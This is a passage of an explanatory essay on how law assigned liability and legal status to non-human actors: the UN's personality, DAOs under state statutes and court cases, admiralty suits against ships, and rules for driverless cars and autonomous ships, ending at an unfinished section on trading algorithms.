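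The Court also held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an entity with "objective international personality". States outside the UN therefore had to accept its status too. An organisation with purposes as broad as keeping the peace could use an argument from function to claim many powers as essential. The opinion limits this risk only by tying each power to a particular duty.

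The UN General Assembly's *Resolution of the General Assembly on Reparation for Injuries* (1949) took up the opinion on 1 December, two days less than a year after the Assembly had asked its question. The delay looks longer if measured from the founding of earlier international organisations, such as the International Labour Organization, which dates from 1919, 30 years before the opinion.

### Groups run through software

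A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs its affairs through software on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Members vote with digital tokens, and programs called smart contracts can carry out the results, for example by paying money from a common treasury. The best-known early example, an investment fund called The DAO, opened in 2016 and lost about a third of its money to an attacker within weeks.

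Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based LLCs in 2018, two years later. In 2021 Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs, using the form it had been first to adopt 44 years earlier. (Some lawyers have proposed placing an AI system inside a company in a similar way.)

Wyoming added a second option in March 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The law treats the association as separate from its members when someone sues over a contract or an injury, according to CryptoSlate. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) defines the association's governing principles to include smart contracts and rules implied by its established practices, so members don't have to write a conventional constitution. In 2025, token holders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange run through software, voted to adopt the DUNA form.

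Alabama and West Virginia passed their own versions in spring 2026. DL News' *How Alabama and West Virginia gave DAOs a much needed win* counts three states that recognise DAOs, but this leaves out states such as Vermont that have other kinds of DAO law. Alabama's House approved the bill by 82 votes to 7, and the law was due to take full effect on 1 October. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Alabama's DUNA Act Just Gave DAOs a Legal Identity* (2026), the law requires at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. A small group, or one formed to share profits, would therefore need another legal form.

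### Members without a statute

A DAO that has not registered under any of these laws can still have legal status as a partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* notes that each general partner is liable for all the partnership's obligations. A creditor can therefore pursue the richest partner for the whole debt.

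The founders of bZx, a system for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, ran it through an LLC until August 2021, when they transferred control to a DAO. One founder, Kyle Kistner, said publicly that if regulators asked them to comply, "we have nothing we can really do". That November a hacker used an infected email attachment to get a developer's private keys and stole about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that, according to users who later sued, would take thousands of years to repay them.

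In *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* (2023), nineteen users of bZx DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation, sued its founders, two of their companies and two investors as its general partners. Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the negligence claim proceed against the investors and one founder, Kyle Kistner, and dismissed it against the others. The law firm Proskauer described this as apparently the first time a court had considered a DAO's status under state law in any depth. The ruling came seven years after the opening of The DAO, an earlier organisation of this kind.

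The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the same organisation under its new name, Ooki DAO, for running an unregistered exchange. Nobody defended it in court. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said anyone who did might be identified as a member and become personally liable.

The federal commodities statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a person under the statute. He fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. The decision has less authority than the CFTC (2023) suggested in calling it precedent-setting, because it was a default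 judgment, and a court entering one assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. However, four outside groups, including a lobby for decentralised finance, filed legal arguments against treating the DAO as an association.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, involved a much larger organisation. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns fees by using it to verify transactions. An investor who lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. Dolphin, a company appearing on Lido's behalf, argued that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because, on the facts alleged, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, so people were running it.

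The judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Lido was a general partnership, with three of the four firms as partners. The complaint did not show that the fourth had taken part in running it. He left open who else was a partner, suggesting that it might be only the founders or everyone who held a token. If every token holder was a partner, the investor who sued would himself have been one while he held his roughly 132 tokens.

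One of the three firms was Andreessen Horowitz. When Alabama passed its DUNA law, the head of policy at the firm's cryptocurrency arm praised the law's "limited liability protections" (The Block, *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities*).

### Templates and gatekeepers

Existing categories made it easier to give all these organisations a legal status. Burke combined a corporation's limited liability with a partnership's rules on transfer and dissolution. Vermont and Wyoming put DAOs into the LLC form, and California's partnership rule covered unregistered DAOs before any legislature had considered them. But as the partnership rule shows, the closest existing category may be one that members would never have chosen. The rule makes somebody liable to an injured user, but it doesn't settle whether a particular token holder is liable.

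The LLC and the UN also each depended on one body whose answer almost everyone else would follow. Such a body can settle a question quickly or delay everyone. For the UN, the International Court of Justice gave governments until 14 February 1949 to send written statements, held hearings in March and answered in April. For the LLC, one of Burke's colleagues reported in July 1980, more than three years after the request, that the IRS still had no final deadline.

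No comparable authority decides the status of DAOs. A state can protect members from a DAO's debts under its own law, but it cannot exempt the DAO from federal rules on commodities or securities. Registration would not have exempted Ooki DAO from CFTC enforcement, because the commodities statute covers corporations and partnerships as well as associations. Congress could set a national rule. Without one, each state legislature, federal agency and court decides part of the question, and ten years after The DAO opened they have not agreed on an answer.

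## How did ships come to be treated as defendants?

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO, and its members were hard to identify. Courts faced absent defendants in disputes over ships long before that. The owner of a ship that sinks another vessel, or leaves port with its repairs unpaid, may live in a country where the victim cannot easily sue. The ship is often the only thing of value within reach, and it can soon leave. Admiralty courts, which hear shipping cases, therefore let people sue the ship itself.

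A lawsuit against a ship is an action in rem (Latin for "against the thing"), as distinct from an action in personam, which is against a person or company. The action in rem is a feature of English law and the legal systems that grew out of it. In France a creditor can also arrest a ship, but the case is against the owner from the start (Corcione, 2013, *Bring the vessel to court*).

### From arrest to sale

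The claimant files a claim naming the ship and asks the court for a warrant to arrest it. A court officer serves the warrant on the ship, after which nobody may move it.

The owner can respond by formally submitting to the court, known as entering an appearance, and offering money or a guarantee as security. The court then releases the ship, and the security replaces it. The case continues like any other lawsuit. Since The Dictator, an 1892 decision, an owner who appears and is legally responsible for the harm must pay the whole judgment, even if it exceeds the ship's value.

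An owner who does not appear in court risks only the ship. The court decides the claim without him and, if the claimant wins, sells the ship and pays the claim from the proceeds. A bank with a mortgage on the ship can join the case to protect its interest. The buyer takes the ship free of earlier claims, which attach to the proceeds instead. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the ship, whether or not they took part in the case.

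### A claim that follows the ship

Some claimants also have a maritime lien, a right to payment out of the ship's value that arises automatically and stays with the ship when its owner sells it. *The Maritime Lien* (2022) lists four main kinds in English law, which secure sailors' wages, salvage (the reward for rescuing a ship), collision damage and bottomry, an obsolete emergency loan that the owner repaid only if the ship arrived safely. No register records these liens, so even a careful buyer may not find them.

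A lien also outranks a mortgage. Suppose a court sells a ship for £4 million, and its owner owes a bank £3 million on a mortgage and £2 million to the victim of a collision. The victim has a lien and takes the full £2 million, which leaves £2 million for the bank. If the mortgage came first, the bank would get its full £3 million and the victim would get £1 million.

The leading case began on 14 December 1848, when a Scottish steamer, the Bold Buccleugh, ran down and sank the barque William in the Humber. Five days later the William's owners started an action in the High Court of Admiralty and sent a warrant to Hull, but the steamer had already left for Leith. They sued its owners in Scotland instead and arrested the ship there, and it was held until its owners gave bail. In June 1849 the steamer's owners sold it for £4,800 to Daniel Harmer, who swore that he knew nothing of the claim. When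 the steamer returned to Hull in August, the William's owners arrested it again and dropped the Scottish case.

In April 1852, the Privy Council decided in *Daniel Harmer v William Errington Bell and Others* that a ship could be held for a collision that happened six months before Harmer bought it. Lawyers usually date the case to 1851. Sir John Jervis held that the lien arose at the moment of the collision and "travels with the thing, into whosesoever possession it may come", provided the victim is reasonably diligent. Harmer's lawyers had argued that a collision created no lien and that an arrest was only a means of making owners come to court, so there was no reason to hold a ship whose new owner had done nothing wrong. Jervis pointed out that if the owners stayed away, an admiralty court still went ahead and made its order against the ship alone.

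Jervis added that a lien exists wherever an action in rem is the proper course. This caused trouble because Parliament had begun in 1840 to let the Admiralty Court hear new kinds of claim, such as those for towage and for supplies to foreign ships. American courts followed Jervis, but the House of Lords did not. In The Henrich Björn (1886), a supplier arrested a ship after its owner had sold it, and the Lords held that the statute gave him only a way to reach his debtor's assets. According to *The Maritime Lien*, England has had two systems of ship arrest ever since, "through accident rather than design". A lien binds a later buyer, but a statutory right of arrest generally does not, unless the claimant started proceedings before the sale.

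### Where the practice came from

Under old English law an object that killed someone was a deodand, a thing to be given to God, and the Crown took it or its value. The owner's innocence was no defence. If one man killed another with a borrowed sword, the lender lost the sword. If a horse struck a man and its owner sold it before the man died, the horse was still forfeit.

The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that the liability of ships came from the same impulse to take revenge on the offending thing. Medieval lawyers cared whether an object that killed someone had been moving, and Holmes considered a ship the most lifelike of moving objects. A manuscript from the reign of Henry VI (1422–61) records that if the motion of a ship killed a man at sea, the admiral could take the ship. Holmes thought that only a belief that ships were like living things could explain some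 rules of his own day. If a customer hired a horse and cart and ran someone down, the victim could not seize the cart from the stable that owned it, but if a hired ship caused a collision, the victim could have the ship sold, even though the owner had no control over the crew.

The resemblance to the deodand is striking, especially in the case of the horse sold before the victim's death, but it is weaker as evidence that the treatment of ships descended from the deodand. The Crown kept a deodand, whereas a lien pays the victim. An unpaid sailor or a salvor also doesn't accuse the ship of wrongdoing. Holmes explained such claims by saying that the same confusion had probably spread from wrongs to contracts. He also conceded that convenience had helped the practice survive, since the ship is the only security available against a foreign owner.

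R. G. Marsden, a historian of the Admiralty Court, offered a more practical explanation in 1886. He argued that judges arrested property to put pressure on defendants who refused to appear, and that the action in rem grew out of this practice. His theory fits the procedure well, because an owner can free the ship by appearing and giving security. But as Griffith Price, whom Corcione quotes, objected in 1940, it is inconsistent with enforcing a lien after a sale. The new owner owes nothing personally, so making him appear would achieve little. Arrest could have begun as a way to pressure owners and later acquired another use. If so, Marsden may be right about its origin, but his theory does not explain the modern law.

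### Guilty ships

American judges were the most explicit in treating the ship itself as guilty. In 1818 Chief Justice John Marshall heard a case about the Little Charles, a schooner accused of breaking a trade embargo. He called it a proceeding "against the vessel for an offence committed by the vessel", and said this held even if the owner had forbidden the offence. Marshall accepted that inanimate matter cannot commit offences, but he reasoned that the law could treat the acts of the crew and master as the ship's because the crew set the ship in motion and the master spoke for it. This reasoning would not cover a ship without a crew. In 1909 the US Supreme Court similarly attributed a manager's crime to a railroad company when it upheld the company's conviction.

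The Supreme Court adopted the idea in a case about a suspected pirate. In August 1822 an American warship captured the Palmyra, an armed brig whose crew had plundered two other vessels. The captain claimed to be a privateer and produced a Spanish commission, but it had expired, named a different captain and described a schooner of 93 tons, while the Palmyra measured 160. An 1819 statute let courts confiscate any vessel from which someone had made a "piratical aggression". The ship's claimants objected that no court had convicted anybody of the offence.

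The US Supreme Court held in *The Palmyra* (1827) that a court could confiscate a ship for piratical aggression without first convicting anyone. At common law, a felon forfeited his goods only after a conviction, but Justice Joseph Story wrote that under statutes like the piracy act, "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender". He added that Congress had provided no personal punishment for piratical aggression, so if confiscation required a conviction, no court could ever confiscate a ship under the statute.

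The claimants still got the Palmyra back, because the judges could not agree on the facts and so the lower court's order to return it stood. They lost the $10,288.58 in damages the lower court had awarded them, because the navy had good grounds for suspicion. OpenJurist, a database of American law, lists 327 later decisions that cite the case, the most recent from March 2026.

The brig Malek Adhel left New York in June 1840 under Captain Joseph Nunez, on what its owners intended as an ordinary trading voyage round Cape Horn. Over the next seven weeks, Nunez fired at passing ships and ordered their crews to send across a chronometer or lamp oil, though he already had a year's supply of oil. He charged a Portuguese captain $20 for the shot fired at him, and his men took a jar of sweetmeats and a dog. At Bahia in Brazil, the crew refused to work until they had seen the American consul, and the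 US Navy seized the ship.

In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the US Supreme Court confiscated a ship even though the government admitted that its owners had never authorised the offences. Justice Story wrote that admiralty courts commonly treated a ship as the offender because this was "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong" or of compensating the victim. The Court returned the cargo, which belonged to the same owners, partly because they were innocent. Story's practical reasons, and a statute that mentioned only vessels, explain the different treatment better than any belief that the ship was to blame.

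### The owner as defendant

In 1987 a fire broke out on the Indian Grace, which was carrying munitions from Sweden to Cochin for the Indian government. Fifty-one shells worth about £9,000 went overboard. India sued the shipowners in Cochin for the missing shells. Before winning that case, it also started an action in rem in London for the loss of the entire cargo, a claim of about £2.6 million according to Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*.

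A 1982 British statute prevents a claimant who has won a case abroad from suing the same party again in England on the same cause of action. India replied that the parties were different, because it had sued a company in Cochin and was suing a ship in London. The Privy Council had accepted a similar distinction in 1852, when it held that the Scottish case against the Bold Buccleugh's owners did not block the English case against the ship. The Admiralty judge agreed with India, but the Court of Appeal reversed him.

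The House of Lords dismissed India's appeal in The Indian Grace (No 2) on 16 October 1997. Lord Steyn said that the idea of a ship as a defendant "was always a fiction". It had helped the Admiralty Court defend and enlarge its jurisdiction against rival courts, he said, but the reorganisation of the English courts in the 1870s had removed the need for it. He held that the owners were the real defendants from the moment the claimant served the writ, even if they never appeared.

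The facts support his argument. India had served its writ on a sister ship, the Indian Endurance, which had carried none of the munitions. Modern statutes allow this, and it makes sense only if the suit is against the owner.

Lord Steyn did not say how his view applied to maritime liens, which he "put to one side" because the case did not involve one. Corcione thinks this omission undermines the judgment, since an action in rem can succeed against a buyer who had nothing to do with the original claim. One commentator welcomed the decision and called the old fiction "faintly absurd", but commentators disagree about whether courts in other countries, which are not bound by it as English courts are, should follow it.

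### The ship as an early company

Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, takes the fiction more seriously. He argues that maritime law built a form of business organisation around the merchant ship that had most of the features of a modern company, at a time when most businesses on land were still partnerships. Several investors often owned a ship together. The table compares their position in nineteenth-century American law with that of partners and shareholders.

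| Feature | Ship with several owners | Partnership | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' liability for what the crew or employees do | Up to the value of the ship | Unlimited | Up to what they invested |
| Selling a share | No consent needed | Other partners must accept the newcomer | Usually no consent needed |
| Management | Master at sea, often an agent in port | Each partner can bind the others | Directors |
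| Suing in its own name | No | Generally no | Yes |

Anderson considers the maritime lien the most important factor. A company's creditors have a claim on its assets ahead of its shareholders' personal creditors, so a supplier can decide whether to give the company credit without investigating its owners. The lien did the same for a ship, because a creditor who held one was paid before the owners' other creditors, whoever the owners were. Anderson argues that partnership law could not achieve this by contract alone, because a contract does not bind third parties. He also thinks company law could usefully follow maritime law, which generally ranks accident victims ahead of ordinary contract creditors.

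He does not claim that the company descended from the ship, and he reports no evidence that it did. He thinks the two developed separately because investors in both had the same problems. If so, the slow progress of general incorporation probably mattered less in shipping than in manufacturing, because part-owners of ships had some of the advantages of a company before any legislature offered them one.

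### Liability without personhood

Holmes believed that judges had treated ships as if they were alive and had misled themselves by doing so. He wrote that saying a ship must pay for a wrong is a dramatic way of describing the sale of one person's property to pay for what another person did. If he and Lord Steyn are right, ships never became persons by being sued.

The cases support them on personhood, but they do not show that an action in rem is always really an action against the owner. Harmer owed the William's owners nothing, and the owners of the Malek Adhel had done nothing wrong. American courts have also held ships liable for the negligence of people who had hired them. In all these situations the ship is liable and its owner is not. But that does not make the ship a person, just as a house is not a person because a mortgage on it can bind a later buyer. Jervis likewise described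 the lien as a "claim or privilege upon a thing".

American judges did speak of ships as persons. The Supreme Court wrote in 1902 that a ship "is born when she is launched" and can make contracts and commit wrongs. Anderson adds that a ship can in a sense own things, such as a fishing permit, because its creditors can claim them along with the hull. These rules all help other people collect from the ship but give it no claims of its own. Anderson acknowledges that the Supreme Court refused in 1869 to let a steamboat bring an appeal in its own name.

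Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of protections and responsibilities. On this account, a ship is nearly the opposite of an infant, because it has some of a person's responsibilities but none of the protections. People own it, and a court can sell it to pay its debts. Anderson's comparison with the company still shows how much of a company's economic function a legal system can provide by attaching debts to a piece of property, but it is weaker as an argument that the property became a person.

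### Practice before theory

The delay can't usefully be measured from the arrival of ships, because ships are older than any court that heard a case about them. The procedure of suing a ship is easier to date. A report from the reign of James I, which ended in 1625, already says that a claimant should proceed against the ship and goods and not against the party. Yet in 1852, at least 227 years later, the Privy Council could find no authority directly on whether a collision claim survived the sale of the ship. The House of Lords separated liens from other rights of arrest in 1886, 34 years after that, and named the owner as the real defendant in an ordinary action in rem in 1997, after another 111 years.

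Courts could leave the theory unsettled for so long because most claims did not depend on it. A sailor who wanted his wages could arrest the ship and get paid, whether the judge thought he was suing the ship or its owner. The difference mattered only when something unusual happened, such as a sale before the arrest, a crime the owner knew nothing about or a second lawsuit in another country. Every leading case depended on a fact of that kind. Courts could settle such disputes fairly quickly once they arose. The William's owners, for example, had a decision three years and four months after the collision.

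*The Maritime Lien* argues that the lien should now be abolished, because insurance pays most collision and salvage claims and because buyers and lenders should be able to find out what claims are attached to a ship. It concedes that the case is finely balanced for sailors' wages. It also raises the question of whether the owner is the real defendant when the claimant has a maritime lien, which the House of Lords left open in 1997 and which was still open in 2022.

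## Who counts as the driver when no human drives?

When courts held a ship liable for a collision, they could usually identify a crew who had steered it badly. Road law relied even more on the assumption that a human was at the controls. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and national laws place most of their duties on that person. Drivers must pass a test, hold a licence, stay sober and stop after an accident. If a car runs a red light, police ticket whoever is at the wheel. If it kills someone, prosecutors ask whether the driver was careless, and the victim's family usually claims against the driver's insurer.

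When a car drives itself, no single candidate can take over all these duties. The software can steer but cannot be imprisoned, the company that wrote it can pay a fine but cannot take an eyesight test, and the passenger may be asleep. Lawmakers therefore had to decide separately who needs a licence, who gets the ticket, who pays for injuries and whom to prosecute.

When Google began testing self-driving cars on California roads in 2009, it avoided the question of who counts as the driver by keeping a licensed employee behind the wheel who could take over. No statute mentioned such cars, but the law could treat the employee as the driver of an ordinary car.

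### The first state laws

Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in June 2011. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules, which took effect in March 2012. They define the operator as the person who starts the automated system, even if that person is not in the car. Someone who sends an empty car across town is therefore responsible if it runs a red light.

California's governor signed a law allowing road tests of self-driving cars in September 2012. According to Fortune (2016), the law gave officials until January 2015 to write rules on licensing and testing. Texas went further in 2017. It made the owner of the driving system the operator under traffic law, treated the system itself as licensed, and did not require companies to get a permit.

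### Software as the driver, for some purposes

In the United States, the states regulate drivers, while the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars. Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and many required controls or warning lights near that person. In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, how they applied to its design.

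NHTSA (2016) replied 84 days later that the software was the driver. Because no occupant could drive the car, NHTSA identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was driving it.

Even with this interpretation, Google's design did not meet every standard. The brake standard required a "foot control", and NHTSA pointed out that the software had neither feet nor hands. An interpretation could not override the plain words of a standard, so NHTSA would have to amend the standard itself. Warning lights had to be visible to the driver, but NHTSA had no test for whether a light was visible to software. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions in the meantime. The letter covered only Google's design and vehicle standards, so it did not decide who would get a ticket or pay for a crash. The transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers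 still had to prove that their cars met the standards, IndustryWeek reported.

NHTSA took more than ten years to propose the amendment. A draft reached the White House for review on 6 May 2026, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), and NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement the following month (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The old standards still applied in September. Techdirt reported that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had obtained an exemption, and that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

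### Germany and the treaty

Germany changed its road traffic law in June 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system was driving. Whoever switched the system on still counted as the driver and had to stay alert enough to take over when the car signaled them to, or when it was obvious that they should.

A second law, in force from July 2021, allowed cars with nobody at the controls in areas the authorities had approved. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre from a control room. The rules on compensation needed less change because, since 1909, German law has made a car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, pay for injuries even if nobody was at fault.

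Germany acted a year before the Vienna Convention clearly permitted it to. An amendment to the convention, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a car uses an automated system that complies with technical rules and national law. It does not classify the system as the driver.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was behind the wheel.

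Federal accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

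Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, but the criminal case took more than five years. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor had issued an order under which whoever was testing or operating a car with nobody aboard could be ticketed for its traffic violations. The order did not help Vasquez, because she was in the driver's seat. Prosecutors could apply ordinary criminal law much more easily to her conduct than to Uber's decisions about software and staffing, although the investigators had criticised both.

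### The British scheme

Britain's law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, studied self-driving cars from 2018 to January 2022. They recommended that people should not be prosecuted for driving done by a machine. Parliament adopted most of their scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024.

Under the Act, a minister can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must set the safety principles so that authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test for authorisation. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.

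Some cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. Suppose a woman reads a novel while her authorised car drives her along a motorway, and the car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist. She commits no driving offence. But she still counts as the driver for other purposes, so she can be guilty of drink-driving if she is over the limit. Her immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or where the car is parked if she walks away from it. She also loses the immunity if she has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it should not.

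The immunity can also end during the journey. If the car signals her to take over, she has a set time to do so. After that she can be prosecuted for how the car is driven, even if she is still reading. But the car must deal safely with her failure to respond, and she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to do so. In court she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that her time had not run out.

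For cars that don't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Using a car that has neither a driver nor a licensed operator carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone.

The minister can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if the car "has committed a traffic infraction". This wording describes the car as the offender, as American judges did with ships, but the company loses the authorisation. Insurers compensate injured road users under a 2018 act. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers will also be able to order regulated companies that break the rules to provide redress, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

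Most of the Automated Vehicles Act is not yet in force. The law firm Lewis Silkin (July 2024) expected self-driving cars on British roads by 2026. The government now plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* (2025).

| Rule | In force from |
|---|---|
| Insurers compensate victims (2018 act) | 2021 |
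| Offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts cover software | 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing cars as self-driving | 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, self-driving entities and the user's immunity | Planned for 2027 |

The 2026 dates come from two Digital Policy Alert notices, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The marketing date comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

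Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. They licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs instead of using the new permits (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*), so a licensed human must sit in the driver's seat and remain legally responsible, even while the software drives. At that time, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The government grants the permits, but only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. When the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) appeared in October, Transport for London had not yet published its guidance on how it would decide whether to consent.

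### Tickets in California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, for an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no human driver to give it to. Parking tickets go to a vehicle's registered owner, so San Francisco could still issue them, and Waymo's cars received 589 there in 2024.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice must identify the alleged violation and its time and place (Plural Policy). Critics object that the statute does not specify what happens to a company that receives one, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

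The state's motor vehicle department can respond by limiting a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company with a bad record could therefore lose part of its business. This could deter it more than a fine like the one a human driver pays for running a red light, but only if officials use the notices to decide when to impose limits.

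The same regulations give companies duties that would make little sense for an individual driver. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official message.

### Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of self-driving cars. The House passed a bill in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate. A new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set federal safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. One of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, voted against it, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

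Rules for driverless trucks had wider support. A House committee approved them 62 to 2 in May, as part of a $580 billion highway bill. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that manufacturers would have to show that a driverless truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. Anyone driving a truck remotely would need a commercial licence, and time spent monitoring one would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

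Despite that title, the full House never voted on the bill. Davis (2026), writing for a campaign group that opposes the bill, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress meets in January 2027 (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee then, does not want to start over (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

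### A captain on shore

Shipping regulators have kept a human in charge of the ship but moved that person ashore. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. Until then, such ships relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual countries, according to gCaptain (2026).

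Under the code, every ship should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master can work from a control centre on land if nobody is aboard. Da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. The UN's treaty on the law of the sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master but does not require the master to be on the bridge. The IMO could therefore allow crewless ships without the kind of amendment the Vienna Convention needed.

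Da Luz worries that a master on shore could be responsible for a ship without being able to control it, because the connection might fail or the software might act too fast for him to intervene. Masters must also help people in danger at sea, so a crewless ship needs rescue equipment that works unattended. The problem resembles Vasquez's, since a rule can make someone responsible without making them likely to prevent an accident. The code does not determine who pays for a collision, but in countries that allow actions in rem, a victim could presumably still sue the ship.

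The International Maritime Organization (IMO) began work on autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Its code for these ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting a mandatory version, which would take effect in January 2032. The voluntary code took eight years from the start of work, and the mandatory one would take 14.

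### Duties for companies

None of these laws made a vehicle a legal person. NHTSA called Google's software the driver but, in the same paragraph, described it as "an item of motor vehicle equipment". Texas treated software as licensed but made its owner responsible for traffic violations. Elsewhere, lawmakers did not have to decide whether software can be careless, because they mostly gave the duties to a company, such as a manufacturer in California or an authorised self-driving entity in Britain, and left some with a human supervisor or user.

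The delays depend heavily on the starting date. Google's tests began in 2009, but the cars had human drivers ready to take over. Waymo opened a taxi service with no human drivers to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, which is closer to the first real use of driverless cars.

| Event | Year | From the first tests (2009) | From public driverless taxis (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's law | 2011 | 2 years | 9 years before |
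| NHTSA's letter | 2016 | 7 years | 4 years before |
| Texas's rule, with no permit needed | 2017 | 8 years | 3 years before |
| Germany allows cars with nobody at the controls | 2021 | 12 years | 1 year |
| Vienna Convention amendment in force | 2022 | 13 years | 2 years |
| Britain passes its Act | 2024 | 15 years | 4 years |
| California's notices to manufacturers | 2026 | 17 years | 6 years |
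| Britain implements its Act (planned) | 2027 | 18 years | 7 years |

If driverless cars arrived with the tests, the first ruling took two years and the first general rule took eight. Both came before the Phoenix taxis, which could also count as the arrival. Lawmakers could act early because companies needed legal certainty before they could sell driverless rides, and Google lobbied for Nevada's law. But California didn't give police a way to cite driverless cars until about four years after passengers in San Francisco began paying to ride in them.

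Not all the early rules have lasted. In 2025, about eight years after adopting its first general rule, Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially.

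## What did law decide about trading algorithms and contracting software?

Lawmakers treated contracting software, which came long before driverless cars, much as they later treated those cars. They held a company or person responsible for what the software did and gave it no legal status of its own. Contract law, which determines whether a deal binds the two sides, needed few changes. Market regulation also has to protect people outside the deal, and it took longer to develop and is less uniform.

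### Orders that nobody approves

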